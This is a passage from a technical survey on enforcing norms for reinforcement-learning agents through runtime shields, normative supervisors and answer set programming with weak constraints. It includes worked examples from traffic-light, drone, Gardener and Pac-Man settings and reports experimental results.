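Shields were originally meant for hardware that is too complex to verify, and their notion of recovery comes from that use. In a 2017 example from Könighofer and colleagues, a controller sets the traffic lights for two roads. Its output is a pair of letters, so "gr" means green for the first road and red for the second. The shield enforces two rules. The output must never be "gg", and it must pass through "rr" when changing between "gr" and "rg".

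Suppose the controller makes one mistake, at step 2. Two possible shields would respond as follows:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | rr | **gg** | gr | gr | rr |
| Output with shield A | rr | rg | rr | gr | rr |
| Output with shield B | rr | rr | gr | gr | rr |

Both shields have to replace gg at step 2. Shield A changes it to rg, giving the second road the green light. At step 3, the controller correctly outputs gr, but the lights can't switch directly from rg to gr, so Shield A has to override it with rr. It can't pass on the controller's output until step 4.

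Shield B changes gg to rr. Every output except gg may follow rr, so at step 3 the shield can let the controller's gr through. It returns control after one step instead of two. Changing gg to gr would have worked equally well here, but only because the controller's next output was gr. If that output had been rg, the shield would have had to intervene again. Since the shield can't predict the controller's next output, rr is the best choice.

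The controller makes an error in this example, but the lights never break a rule with either shield. Step 3 or 4 is when the shield stops interfering, not when a violation ends.

### Limits on interference

A $k$-stabilizing shield deviates from the controller for at most $k$ consecutive steps after a wrong output, counting the step with the error. Shield B achieves $k = 1$. An output counts as wrong if it takes the system out of the winning region, even if no rule has been broken yet. The shield has to act that early because it can change only the controller's outputs, and outside the winning region the environment's inputs may be enough to cause a violation later.

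After an error, the shield also needs a starting point for judging the controller's next output. If the first road has green and the controller sends gg, it should have sent either gr or rr. The shield keeps track of both possibilities. A next output of rg would be wrong after gr but correct after rr, so the shield assumes the controller should have sent rr and accepts rg. It records a second error only if the new output is wrong under every possibility. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), who introduced the method in *Shield Synthesis: Runtime Enforcement for Reactive Systems*, call this "innocent until proved guilty".

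In that first version, a second error during recovery put the shield into a fail-safe mode. It still enforced the rules but no longer tried to keep its interference short, so it might never return control. This is reasonable if errors are rare, but a faulty sensor or a bad connection can cause a burst of errors. The 2017 version makes the fail-safe mode optional. Without it, the shield keeps tracking all the states the controller could be in after each new error, and can still recover once the burst is over.

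Handling bursts can make a shield much larger. For one common type of rule, a shield with the fail-safe mode needed 2,901 logic gates and took 5.4 seconds to build, while one that handled bursts instead needed 49,840 gates and took 168 seconds. The difference was much smaller in tests on a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared data connection. Könighofer and colleagues concluded that the time saved there by using the fail-safe mode did not justify losing the ability to recover from repeated errors. However, the shields that handled bursts took longer to recover. For one set of rules, the limit on recovery time rose from one step to five.

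The arbiter also shows that a shield can return control while the controller's record of what has happened is still wrong. The researchers gave the arbiter a bug that made it miscount during a transfer of four data items and start the next transfer too early. The shield blocked this one signal and changed nothing else, but the arbiter behaved as if the new transfer had begun and waited for it to finish. The arbiter matched the real system again only after this nonexistent transfer ended.

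### When no limit exists

Sometimes the controller and the system stay out of sync. For three of the nine rule sets in the arbiter tests, no shield could guarantee any $k$. Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, met the same problem with a surveillance drone. A human operator gives general orders, planning software turns them into waypoints, and a shield checks each waypoint. The drone may fly only between directly connected waypoints and must leave a restricted zone within two time steps.

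Suppose the operator orders the drone to stay at a waypoint inside the zone, and the shield sends it to a waypoint outside instead. The planner continues as if the drone were still in the zone. When the operator picks a new destination, the planner sends the next waypoint on the route from the old position. The drone can't reach that waypoint directly, so the shield has to choose another one on the way. If the operator then changes the destination again, the drone may still be one move behind the position the planner is using. A single forbidden order can therefore lead to an endless series of corrections, even if every later order would have been acceptable from that position.

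Humphrey and colleagues propose admissible shields for such cases. If an admissible shield can guarantee to return control within some number of steps, it does so in as few steps as possible. Otherwise, it chooses the correction that would end the deviation soonest if the controller happened to cooperate. In the drone example, this would mean flying towards the position the planner assumes. The drone catches up if the operator leaves it at one waypoint for a few steps, which is likely because the operator isn't trying to defeat the shield. Admissible shields also tolerate new errors during recovery.

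An admissible shield still guarantees that the combined system follows the rules, and drops only the guarantee about when its interference will end. An agent that has already violated a norm, however, can no longer comply perfectly. It should get out of the violation as quickly as possible, if necessary by overriding its usual policy for a long time.

### Checking for a way back at each step

Solving a game for every possible state becomes impractical for a robot with many moving parts, especially if the arrangement of obstacles can change. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids this by checking only the state the agent is about to enter. The method assumes the designer knows exactly how the robot moves.

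At each step, the shield simulates the learned policy's proposed action, then simulates a backup policy from the resulting state for up to $N$ steps. If the backup policy reaches a region where it can keep the robot safe indefinitely, without breaking a rule on the way, the shield allows the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. The shield is checking whether the next state is recoverable in the sense used in safe exploration. A robot that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one, because the shield either confirms that the next state is recoverable or takes another step along a route it has already checked.

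The backup policy has two parts. A recovery policy brings the robot to a resting point, and an equilibrium policy keeps it there. For a running robot, the first might slow it down and the second might keep it standing. The robot doesn't always have to stop completely, because the learned policy takes over again as soon as its next action passes the test.

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that has to move right while balancing a pole, without letting it tilt more than 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was completely safe even without a shield. In runs of 1,000 steps, it almost never stayed within the limit, while the shielded version remained completely safe. The shield reduced the distance travelled in the shorter runs. A version without the recovery policy was also safe but hardly moved, because it couldn't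 leave the area right around its resting points.

The proof of safety requires the robot to start near a resting point. If the pole has already tilted too far, there is no guarantee, but the algorithm still produces an action. It allows the learned policy's action if that leads straight back to a recoverable state, and otherwise uses the backup policy. This could work as recovery after a violation, but the recovery policy isn't trained for it, because Bastani discards every starting state that already breaks a rule. In the basic version, the policy also earns reward only for reaching a resting point and pays no penalty for breaking rules on the way. The missing penalty is harmless while the shield checks each route in advance, but not when the robot has no safe route left. Keeping the discarded states and adding a penalty for each step in violation would make the recovery policy more useful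 after a violation.

### When the agent has to learn how it moves

Designers rarely know exactly how a robot moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) extends the method to robots whose movements are unknown and partly random. The shield predicts these movements with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. It then calculates a series of ellipsoids, each of which should contain the robot's state at one future step with high probability. The shield lets the learned policy act if every ellipsoid lies within the safe region and the last one lies within a smaller region where the backup policy can keep the robot indefinitely.

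The designer has to supply the backup policy and this smaller region in advance. The agent learns everything else, partly by practising inside its own model, where unsafe actions do no harm. As in RECREG, each step has a risk allowance, and the allowances add up to a limit for the whole run. The guarantee also requires the model to estimate its own uncertainty accurately.

Goodall compared the method with Bastani's and with several others on ten simulated tasks. Bastani's method received the exact equations of motion, without noise or disturbances, so it had an easier job. Both shields had a measured safety probability of 1 on every task at the end of training. The last two columns below show the results of a common alternative, which trains an agent with an adjustable penalty for violations:

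| Task | Reward, Goodall | Reward, Bastani | Reward with a penalty only | Safety with a penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving up a mountain | 91.3 | 85.1 | 73.2 | 0.884 |
| Moving a cart at a target speed | 30.7 | 43.2 | 171.0 | 0.811 |
| Getting past a badly placed obstacle | 22.9 | −1.8 | 34.2 | 0.000 |
| Hopping on one leg | 1,000 | 1,000 | 624 | 0.000 |

An agent given only a penalty sometimes earned more reward by ignoring the rule. On the obstacle task, this agent got the highest reward and was never safe. Safety can also reduce reward, as on the cart task, where the shielded agent earned less than a fifth as much as the unsafe one.

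The score of 1,000 for hopping is misleading because the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot earned one point per step for not falling over, plus a bonus for moving forward, and it stayed upright for the whole run. Goodall attributes the constant overriding to the backup policy, a simple linear controller that could guarantee safety only in a small region.

The shielded agents did commit violations early in training, while their models were still inaccurate. In that situation, Goodall's shield never lets the learned policy act, because the current state has to be safe before anything else can pass the test. The backup controller takes over, and its formula is

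$$u = u_{eq} - K(x - x_{eq})$$

where $x$ is the current state, $x_{eq}$ the resting point, $u_{eq}$ the control input that holds the robot there, and $K$ a fixed matrix. This gives an action in every state, including unsafe ones, and the correction grows with the distance from the resting point. A shield based on a winning region has no such default. However, the controller aims for the resting point and takes no account of norms. It might bring a speeding car back under the limit by slowing it to a stop, but it could also steer straight through an obstacle that lies between the car and its resting point.

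### Goals that must eventually be met

A shield that only prevents bad events can also prevent good ones. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of an arbiter that should grant one of two resources at each request but always grants both. If the shield corrects this every time by granting only the second resource, it enforces the rule, but nobody ever gets the first. They propose a shield that preserves any eventual goal the controller would have met on its own. It doesn't make the controller pursue goals it neglects, because a shield that interferes only when necessary would never step in while there is still time to reach the goal, and there is always time left.

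Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, enforce eventual goals by increasing the pressure gradually. Their shield works with policies that assign a probability $\mu(a)$ to each action $a$. By solving a game, it finds the actions that make the goal unreachable, those that the agent must eventually stop taking, and those that it must take again and again if it keeps having the opportunity. It then adjusts the probabilities:

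$$\mu'(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ makes the goal unreachable} \\ \mu(a) - \gamma n & \text{if the agent must eventually stop taking } a \\ \mu(a) + \gamma m & \text{if the agent must keep taking } a \end{cases}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has taken the action, and $m$ is the number of opportunities it has passed up since it last took this action or an equivalent one. The enforcement parameter $\gamma$ sets how quickly the pressure grows. The shield sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It also removes any action whose probability has fallen to a small threshold.

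Suppose a warehouse robot reaches a junction where it turns towards the delivery point with probability 0.05 and carries on with probability 0.95, and let $\gamma$ be 0.1. After it has passed the turning ten times, the value for turning is 1.05 and the total is 2, so the probability of turning is about 53%. If the threshold is 0.05, the robot has to turn after at most 180 missed opportunities, or 18 if $\gamma = 1$. The designer can change $\gamma$ while the robot is running, for instance to send it to a safe zone after an alarm.

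Anand and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated lunar lander. They trained it to land safely anywhere, then placed a landing pad at random and used the shield to guide it there. The shield's model was a grid of 60 by 60 cells in which each thruster moved the lander by one cell, although the real motion has eight dimensions. In 200 runs, the lander reached the pad 10.5% of the time without a shield, 31% with a shield that only forbade leaving the area or landing elsewhere, and 87% with the new shield. Such a rough model gives no guarantee, but the result shows that a shield can add a goal without retraining.

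This approach could help after a violation if the designer states the norm as a goal. A car that has left its lane can no longer satisfy "never leave your lane", but it can still satisfy "always get back to your lane eventually", and the pressure to return grows the longer it stays away. The designer would still have to penalize each departure separately, as with the follow-up duties in RECREG. The guarantee applies only if the agent is in the winning region, and it sets no deadline for returning.

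### When no safe action is left

A shield needs at least one safe action to offer. In the version of Gardener where the agent is in a small cell whose only exits hold plants, no safe action exists if "do not kill" comes into force while the agent is there. The agent has to move, so it can't comply, and the state is outside the winning region. Könighofer and colleagues write in their 2025 article that it is impossible to compute a shield in such cases, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements if possible.

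In Gardener, the designer could replace "never kill" with "kill at most one plant". The automaton for this rule counts kills, and the agent can leave the cell without breaking the rule. After the first kill, the shield would protect the remaining plants. However, it would allow the first kill even where the agent could have avoided it, because a shield permits every action that keeps the agent in the winning region. To prevent this, the designer would have to start with the strictest rule and relax it only when the agent could not comply.

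An agent can also leave the winning region because the abstraction of the environment is wrong. Suppose the water tank springs a leak and loses 5 litres per second, which is impossible under the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues require their shield to work only in environments that match the abstraction, so any behaviour that contradicts it counts as a win for the agent. In their game that win is permanent, so the shield then permits every action, including closing the inlet valve when the tank is nearly empty.

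Könighofer and colleagues therefore advise designers to add a fallback for states outside the winning region. One option is to allow only the safest available action, which a probabilistic shield can identify as the one with the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state. This works when the agent is in danger but has not yet broken a rule. After a violation, the probability is 1 for every action, so the shield can't rank them. Recovery RL has the same problem.

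The other option is a fixed emergency action, such as braking for a car or landing for a drone. This always gives the agent something to do, even during a violation. Whether the action helps depends on the norm. Braking ends a speeding violation, but a car that stops on the wrong side of the road is still in violation and blocks oncoming traffic.

### The normative supervisor

The normative supervisor, a rule-checker that Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built for Pac-Man, handles these cases differently. Like a preemptive shield, it filters the agent's options before the agent chooses, but it checks the norms at every step instead of solving a game in advance. It turns the labels of the current state into facts and combines them with the norms, which are written in defeasible deontic logic, where one rule can override another. A theorem prover then works out which moves comply, and the agent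 takes the one with the highest Q-value.

If no move complies with the norms, the supervisor compares the moves by which norms each would keep or break, and offers the agent the least bad ones. This requires a way to compare different violations, such as killing a frog and killing a plant.

In the Pac-Man experiments, the supervisor reduced the number of ghosts eaten under the "vegan" norm from about 1.7 per game to nearly zero. It looks only one step ahead, so it couldn't keep Pac-Man out of corridors where scared ghosts might trap him. A shield with a model of the maze would steer him away from those corridors where possible.

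The supervisor, by contrast, evaluates each step separately and doesn't depend on staying in a winning region, so it still works after a violation. It can also apply duties that arise from a violation, as it did for the merchant who met bandits. A designer could therefore use a shield while the agent can comply and switch to a supervisor when it can't.

Even then, choosing the least bad move may not lead to the fewest violations. Suppose the small cell in Gardener has two exits, each with one plant in it. One exit leads to a clear path to the target, and the other leads to a corridor with three more plants. Either move kills one plant, so the supervisor treats them as equal and the agent takes the one with the higher Q-value. If that exit leads to the corridor, the agent kills four plants instead of one. The agent would need to plan several moves ahead to tell the exits apart.

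## How does a logic solver compute an emergency plan?

The agent in Gardener has to compare whole sequences of moves, including moves the frogs might make, to choose well between two exits. Adam and Eiter do this with answer set programming (ASP). The programmer writes logical rules that define what counts as a solution, and a general-purpose search program called a solver looks for one.

### Rules and answer sets

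A rule has the form `head :- body` and means that the head is true if everything in the body is true. A rule without a body is a fact. Here are one fact and one rule:

```
crossing.
walk :- crossing, not train.
```

`not` stands for default negation, so `not train` is true as long as no rule in the program derives `train`. In *Answer Set Programming*, Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2009) use this railway crossing, John McCarthy's example, to show the risk of default negation. An agent with this program crosses the tracks whenever it has no evidence of a train. With strong negation, written `-train`, the agent crosses only when it can prove that no train is coming.

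An answer set is a set of statements that satisfies the rules and contains nothing the rules don't support. Take two rules that depend on each other:

```
north :- not east.
east :- not north.
```

To test a candidate set, we delete every rule with a `not` condition that the set contradicts, then delete the remaining `not` conditions. The candidate is an answer set if it satisfies the rules that are left and no smaller subset does. For the set containing only `north`, we delete the second rule and the first becomes the fact `north`, so the set passes. The set containing only `east` passes in the same way. The set containing both fails because we delete both rules, which leaves nothing to support either statement.

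The program therefore has two answer sets, one for each direction. A disjunction, `north | east.`, expresses the same choice in one line. Since answer sets are minimal, each contains only one of the two directions, unless another rule forces both.

A rule with an empty head is a hard constraint, and it eliminates every answer set in which its body is true. A weak constraint, which starts with `:~`, instead adds a penalty when its body is true. The label `[5@2]`, for example, means a penalty of 5 at priority level 2. The solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level first and uses lower levels only to break ties.

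### Why norms are weak constraints

A wall should be a hard constraint because it makes a move impossible, but a norm should be a weak constraint because a move that violates it is still possible, though wrong. If "do not kill" were a hard constraint and every plan killed something, the program would have no answer set, and the agent would be stuck, as it is when a shield has no safe action to offer. With a weak constraint, the solver returns the plan with the lowest penalty.

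*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) shows how to encode several kinds of norm this way. Levels express strict priority. If a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner and then has to take a child to hospital, the duty to the child goes one level higher. Weights express trade-offs, so three obligations of weight 1 can balance one of weight 3. The encoding also separates exceptions from contrary-to-duty obligations. In the paper's version of the cottage example, fences are allowed by the sea, so an owner there has no duty to paint the fence white. An inland owner who has put up a fence must paint it white.

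They tested the encoding by using it in place of the theorem prover in the normative supervisor for Pac-Man. One set of norms required Pac-Man to stop for one move whenever he had eaten a ghost. It also forbade him to eat the blue ghost at any time, and the orange one unless he had already eaten a ghost. The supervisor solves a new program at every step, so it had to copy the fact that he had eaten a ghost into each later program. He ate an average of 0.002 blue and 0.043 orange ghosts per game.

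Hatschka and colleagues concede that even simple norms can need many constraints, because the programmer has to work out which moves could lead to a violation. Norms such as "see to it that the child stays dry" are especially difficult, since a violation may follow indirectly from something harmless. Adam and Eiter's program reduces this work by deriving the consequences of each move automatically.

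### Guessing the agent's moves

The program has a generating part, which proposes plans, and a checking part, which tests them against whatever the frogs might do. Suppose the agent is in column 2, row 3, or (2,3) for short, with rows counted from the top. The target is at (4,3), a plant is in between at (3,3), and a frog is at (4,5). There are no walls nearby. With a horizon of two steps, a slightly simplified generating part looks like this:

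```
plant(3,3).
player(0,2,3).
north(T) | south(T) | west(T) | east(T) :- T = 1..2.
player(T,C+1,R) :- player(T-1,C,R), east(T).
:~ player(T,C,R), plant(C,R). [1@2,T]
#maximize { S@1,T : score(S,T) }.
```

Capital letters are variables for time, column, row and score. The two facts give the plant's position and the agent's position at time 0. The disjunction selects one move per step, which gives 16 possible plans. The next rule moves the agent one column to the right if it goes east, and three similar rules cover the other directions. The weak constraint adds a penalty of 1 whenever the agent is on a plant.

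The last line makes the solver prefer moves that the learned policy ranks highly. The moves in a cell are scored, for example from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, and the solver adds up the scores of the chosen moves. This total is at level 1, which has lower priority than the penalties, so the learned preferences only break ties, as the policy fix requires.

Ranks are cruder than Q-values. In the earlier table, north had a Q-value of 9.0, east 8.7 and south 4.1. Their ranks are 4, 3 and 2, so the large drop from east to south counts the same as the tiny drop from north to east.

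The weak constraint's label includes `T` so that the solver counts penalties at different time steps separately. Under the standard definition, given for example in *2-ASP(Q) programs with weak constraints* (Cuteri, Mazzotta and Ricca, 2026), the solver counts penalties with identical labels only once. Adam and Eiter's printed rule has the label `[1@2]`, without the time step, so killing two plants would incur the same penalty as killing one.

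The generating part may use only what the agent can predict, so the frog doesn't appear in it. Suppose the policy ranks the moves in the starting cell as east, south, north, west, that east is the best move in each of the next cells, and that north is second best at (2,4). These are the four plans that matter:

| Plan | Agent's path | Plants killed | Could the frog die? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
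| East, east | (3,3), (4,3) | 1 | Yes, at step 2 | 8 |
| South, east | (2,4), (3,4) | 0 | Yes, at step 2 | 7 |
| North, east | (2,2), (3,2) | 0 | No | 6 |
| South, north | (2,4), (2,3) | 0 | No | 6 |

On the generating part alone, the solver would choose south and then east.

### Checking the plan against every frog

Another disjunction could guess the frog's moves, and a hard constraint could forbid the agent and the frog from sharing a cell, but the solver would then choose the frog's moves as well as the agent's. The frog has 16 possible two-move paths, and only two end at (3,4). The solver can pick one of the other 14 and accept the plan "south, east". An ordinary constraint therefore shows only that the agent could avoid a violation with luck.

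Adam and Eiter need plans that avoid a violation in every case, and for this they use a technique called saturation. In simplified form, the checking part is:

```
frog(0,4,5).
f_north(T) | f_south(T) | f_west(T) | f_east(T) :- T = 1..2.
ok(0).
ok(T) :- player(T,C,R), frog(T,C2,R2), C != C2, ok(T-1).
ok(T) :- player(T,C,R), frog(T,C2,R2), R != R2, ok(T-1).
sat :- ok(2).
f_north(T) :- sat, T = 1..2.
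:- not sat.
```

Further rules, left out here, move the frog and repeat the second-last line for its other three directions. `ok(T)` means that the frog has survived up to step `T` because it was always in a different column or row from the agent. If the frog survives the whole plan, `sat` becomes true, and the program then adds every frog move at every step. The resulting "saturated" set is impossible on the board, since the frog moves in all four directions at once, but it is the same for every harmless frog path. The final constraint accepts only answer sets that contain `sat`.

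Under the plan "north, east", the frog survives whichever path it takes, so `sat` is true and all the other frog moves follow. No smaller set satisfies the rules, so the saturated set is an answer set and the plan passes.

With the plan "south, east", the frog can meet the agent at (3,4) by going west and then north. In that case `ok(2)` and `sat` don't follow, and the program adds no more frog moves. The result is a smaller set, contained in the saturated one, that satisfies all the rules used in the minimality test, since the final constraint drops out when the set being tested contains `sat`. The saturated set is therefore not minimal, so it isn't an answer set. The final constraint eliminates the smaller set because it lacks `sat`, so a single fatal frog path is enough to rule out a plan.

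The program also has to prevent impossible frog moves from ruling out good plans. If a guess puts the frog inside a wall, another rule makes `sat` true, so the guess can't rule out the plan.

In the example, the two remaining plans, "north, east" and "south, north", have equal scores. The second returns the agent to where it started. Adam and Eiter penalise plans that repeat a state, which breaks the tie in favour of "north, east".

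*Beyond NP* (2019) notes that programmers consider saturation difficult, and a *Technical Report* (2018) on inconsistency in answer set programs traces much of the difficulty to default negation. For example, the program can reject a safe plan if it derives `ok(T)` from `not killed(T)`, a seemingly natural choice. This happens because the frog also passes through walls in the saturated set. If only a wall protects the frog from the agent, the set contains `killed(T)` even though no real frog could get there. Adam and Eiter's rules avoid this by requiring a difference in column or row, which needs no `not`.

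### When no plan is safe

If every plan puts a frog at risk, the program so far has no answer set. A weak constraint against sharing a cell with a frog wouldn't help, because the saturated set has the frog in many places at once and the penalties would be wrong. Adam and Eiter instead let the solver excuse individual steps at a price:

```
good(T) | bad(T) :- T = 1..2.
ok(T) :- bad(T).
#minimize { 1@3,T : bad(T) }.
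```

If the solver marks a step as bad, the step counts as compliant but adds a penalty of 1 to the plan. The solver chooses which steps to mark when it chooses the agent's moves, before accounting for what the frog does, so saturation doesn't affect the marks.

As printed, however, these rules don't count violations properly. Marking a step as bad makes `ok` true for that step even if a frog could have died earlier. The solver can therefore mark only the last step as bad and accept the whole plan with a penalty of 1, however many frogs are at risk. Changing the middle rule to `ok(T) :- bad(T), ok(T-1)` would add a penalty for each dangerous step.

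The corrected count still differs from the count in the definition of a policy fix. Suppose the agent's route could hit the same frog at step 2 or at step 4. The program counts two bad steps, but the frog can die only once, so the worst case is one death.

The priority levels also contain a moral judgement. Risks to frogs are at level 3 and dead plants at level 2, so the agent would trample any number of plants to avoid a 2-in-16 risk to one frog. A designer who disagrees can put both at the same level and weight them. For the utility-based policy fix, rewards must also be at that level.

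### Alternatives to saturation

*Beyond NP* introduced a more direct notation, ASP(Q), which adds quantifiers to answer set programming. The programmer writes one program for the plan and another for the frogs, and requires some answer set of the first to pass a check for every answer set of the second. *Quantifying over Optimum Answer Sets* (Mazzotta, Ricca and Truszczynski, 2024) added weak constraints to ASP(Q).

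Cuteri and colleagues solve such programs by searching for counterexamples. In Gardener, the solver would propose "south, east", find the frog path that defeats it, add this path to a list, and then look for a plan that no path on the list defeats. It would stop when it could find no path that defeats the latest plan. This may be much faster than considering all frog paths together. But the weak constraints that rank plans in ASP(Q) can refer only to the plan, so penalizing a possible frog death would still require something like the good and bad steps. Adam and Eiter suggest ASP(Q) as an alternative but haven't tested it.

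The plan can also depend on what the agent sees, so that the agent can choose a passage after seeing where a frog has gone. Fandinno, Laferrière and colleagues compute such conditional plans in *Planning with Incomplete Information in Quantified Answer Set Programming* (2021), using a related notation that also has quantifiers. Finding these plans is PSPACE-complete even when their length is limited, so the problem is too complex for ordinary ASP.

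In a thesis at TU Wien, Schmitt (2025) combined Q-learning with telingo, a solver designed for rules about time, and tested the combination on contrary-to-duty obligations in an extended version of the game FrozenLake. Adam and Eiter decided against telingo because it can't derive facts about earlier steps from later ones. Saturation requires such derivations, since the frog's survival at the last step adds moves at the first.

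### Three ways to save time

Before solving, the solver has to replace the variables in each rule with every combination of values they might take. This step, called grounding, is often the slowest. Adam and Eiter use the solver clingo and reduce the work in three ways.

The solver grounds the program once and reuses it, rather than grounding it again after every move. The programmer declares in advance every position the agent, plants and frogs could have, then switches the current ones on and the others off before each new plan. This makes the start slower, because the solver has to prepare for states that may never occur. Anything missing from the declaration, such as a new kind of animal, requires further grounding.

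They also split each position into separate statements for column and row. One rule compares only the agent's column with the frog's, but `player(T,C,R)` and `frog(T,C2,R2)` also include their rows. On a 10 by 10 grid, the agent and the frog can each be in 100 cells, so the rule has 10,000 combinations per time step. After the split, it has about 100. On a 100 by 100 grid, the numbers are 100 million and 10,000.

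Splitting works only for properties that can be handled independently. To tell whether the agent is on a plant, the program needs the column and row together. With several frogs, it also has to track which column belongs to which row, or it might combine one frog's column with another's row and find a frog where there is none.

The third method, windowing, encodes only the cells within a radius $r$ of the agent. A square window reaching five cells in each direction contains 121 cells, whether the board has 400 or 10,000. Planning time therefore hardly grows with board size.

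Windowing leaves out everything beyond the window. A frog and the agent can each move one cell closer per step, so the window is only sure to contain every relevant frog for the next $r/2$ steps. In the example, the frog is four moves from the agent. If the window covered only cells up to three moves away, the program would leave out the frog and choose "south, east", which could kill the frog on the second step. Adam and Eiter's tests combine radii of 3 and 5 with horizons of up to six steps, so their longer plans offer no guarantee about frogs that start outside the window. If the target is also outside the window, only the learned preferences guide the agent towards it.

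### Planning with penalties but no learned policy

In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, published in December 2025, Vineel Tummala and Daniela Inclezan also use ASP to find plans with low penalties, but their agent hasn't learned anything beforehand. In their main example, a self-driving car in a town with 14 locations must reach a destination, and the planner chooses its route and speed.

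The designer writes the norms in a policy language, and a translator turns them into ASP. A norm can be strict or have exceptions, and each prohibition or obligation can carry a penalty. For example, where the limit is under 55 mph, the penalty is 1 point for driving 5 to 10 mph over it, 2 points for 10 to 19 mph over, and 3 points for 20 mph or more over. Whenever the car breaks a norm, the program records the norm, the time step and the penalty.

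Weak constraints then rank the plans by total penalty and travel time. Penalties normally have the higher priority, but in an emergency travel time does. In one scenario, the emergency plan takes 30 units of time and incurs 15 penalty points for ignoring a "Do not enter" sign and speeding on every stretch of road. The normal plan takes 67 units, incurs none, and includes a stop for a school bus.

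Tummala and Inclezan make an exception for norms that protect people. A hard constraint rules out every plan in which the car fails to stop for pedestrians or school buses, even in an emergency. If all plans would harm someone, the designer can replace the hard constraint with a weak constraint at the highest priority level.

The protection covers only the norms the designer has marked. In another emergency scenario, pedestrians are crossing at the next junction. The car stops for them as required, but it approaches at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone. Speeding carries an ordinary penalty, so the planner accepts the penalty to save time, although speeding endangers the same pedestrians.

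Without a learned policy, the designer has to specify everything the car should take into account, including how long each action takes. Adam and Eiter's agent gets its preferences from its Q-table, but has to be trained first. The car's planner is also given in advance the times when a school bus will stop or people will cross, so it doesn't need saturation. A pedestrian who might step out would require the same kind of check as a frog. Even without that check, an improved version of the planner took about 3 to 6 seconds per plan in the town.

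The penalty framework's main advantage is that its plans are easier to explain. Tummala and Inclezan argue that plain weak constraints make it hard to see which norms an agent broke, and that their policy language also helps designers find contradictory or ambiguous norms. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) presents a supervisor for reinforcement-learning agents with a similar aim, combining a solver for deontic ASP with a tool that explains the solver's results. Adam and Eiter's `bad(T)` marks only the time of a possible violation. With a separate mark for each norm, their program could also report which norm the agent was about to break.

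## How well do emergency plans work in experiments?

Adam and Eiter tested their planner on Gardener, Pac-Man and a simulated computer network. In each, they ran an agent that knew nothing of the norms, first alone and then with the planner, and counted the violations. They used the utility-based policy fix. In both games, the penalty for a violation was larger than the reward for any action, and it was larger the earlier the violation came in a plan. An agent that can't avoid a violation within its current plan therefore delays it, since it may be avoidable in a later plan.

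### Gardener

The main results are for boards of 100 by 100 cells, with walls in a quarter of the cells. Ten boards have 1,000 plants and no frogs, and ten have 250 plants and 250 frogs. The two columns of kills below aren't directly comparable because the mixed boards have half as many living things. The agent replans after every move. The radius is the number of cells the planner's window reaches in each direction.

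| Radius | Horizon | Kills, plants only | Time per move | Kills, mixed boards | Time per move | Start-up, mixed boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | – | 11.2 | 0 s | 6.80 | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| 3 | 1 | 6.0 | 0.18 s | 3.26 | 0.28 s | 0.4 s |
| 3 | 2 | 5.4 | 0.18 s | 2.88 | 0.30 s | 0.5 s |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.20 s | 1.74 | 0.47 s | 1.4 s |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.28 s | 1.50 | 1.44 s | 3.5 s |
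| 5 | 1 | 6.0 | 0.27 s | 3.02 | 0.42 s | 1.0 s |
| 5 | 2 | 5.3 | 0.27 s | 2.62 | 0.51 s | 2.3 s |
| 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.28 s | 1.66 | 1.42 s | 12.6 s |
| 5 | 6 | 2.7 | 0.41 s | 1.68 | 6.53 s | 54.8 s |

Planning one step ahead prevents about half the kills. The other half remain on the boards without frogs, even though the agent can always step back to the cell it came from after its first move. This is probably because Adam and Eiter discourage wandering. Plans that repeat a state incur a penalty, and the reward for following the learned policy grows when the agent returns to a cell. A one-step planner that meets a plant can't check whether there is a short way around it, so after some delay the agent probably walks through. With a horizon of four steps, the planner can find a short detour.

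A longer horizon helps only if the window is large enough. With a radius of 3, extending the horizon from four steps to six saved no more plants, presumably because the longer plans ran past the edge of the window, where the program has no data on plants. With a radius of 5, the same change reduced the number of plants killed from 3.5 to 2.7. Widening the window made no difference with a one-step horizon. The agent killed 6.0 plants with either radius, because only the neighbouring cells matter at that range.

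Planning takes far longer when the board includes frogs. At the largest setting, the planner took 55 seconds to start and 6.5 seconds per move on a server with two 12-core processors. The agent killed slightly more than it did with the same horizon and the smaller window, which took 1.4 seconds per move. The averages for the mixed boards are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 runs per setting. If so, the totals were 84 kills at the largest setting and 75 with the smaller window, and chance could easily explain the difference. Still, there is no sign that the extra computing time helped.

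One explanation might be that the planner prepares for every possible frog movement. A window of radius 5 contains about three frogs on average, and on an open board each could be in any of 49 cells by the sixth step. The planner may then find some risk in nearly all its long plans and have little basis for choosing between them.

Adam and Eiter also let the agent carry out two moves before replanning. The solver then runs half as often, which halves the average time per move. On the mixed boards with radius 3 and horizon 6, the average fell from 1.44 to 0.73 seconds. But each plan still takes as long to compute, so the agent waits about 1.4 seconds before one move and hardly at all before the next. For a car that must react by a deadline, the longest wait matters more than the average.

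Total kills barely changed when the agent replanned less often, but on the mixed boards it killed fewer plants in all six settings and more frogs in five of them. It killed more frogs because it makes its second move without checking where they have gone. The drop in plant kills is harder to explain. Perhaps an agent that commits to two moves is less likely to turn back halfway through a detour.

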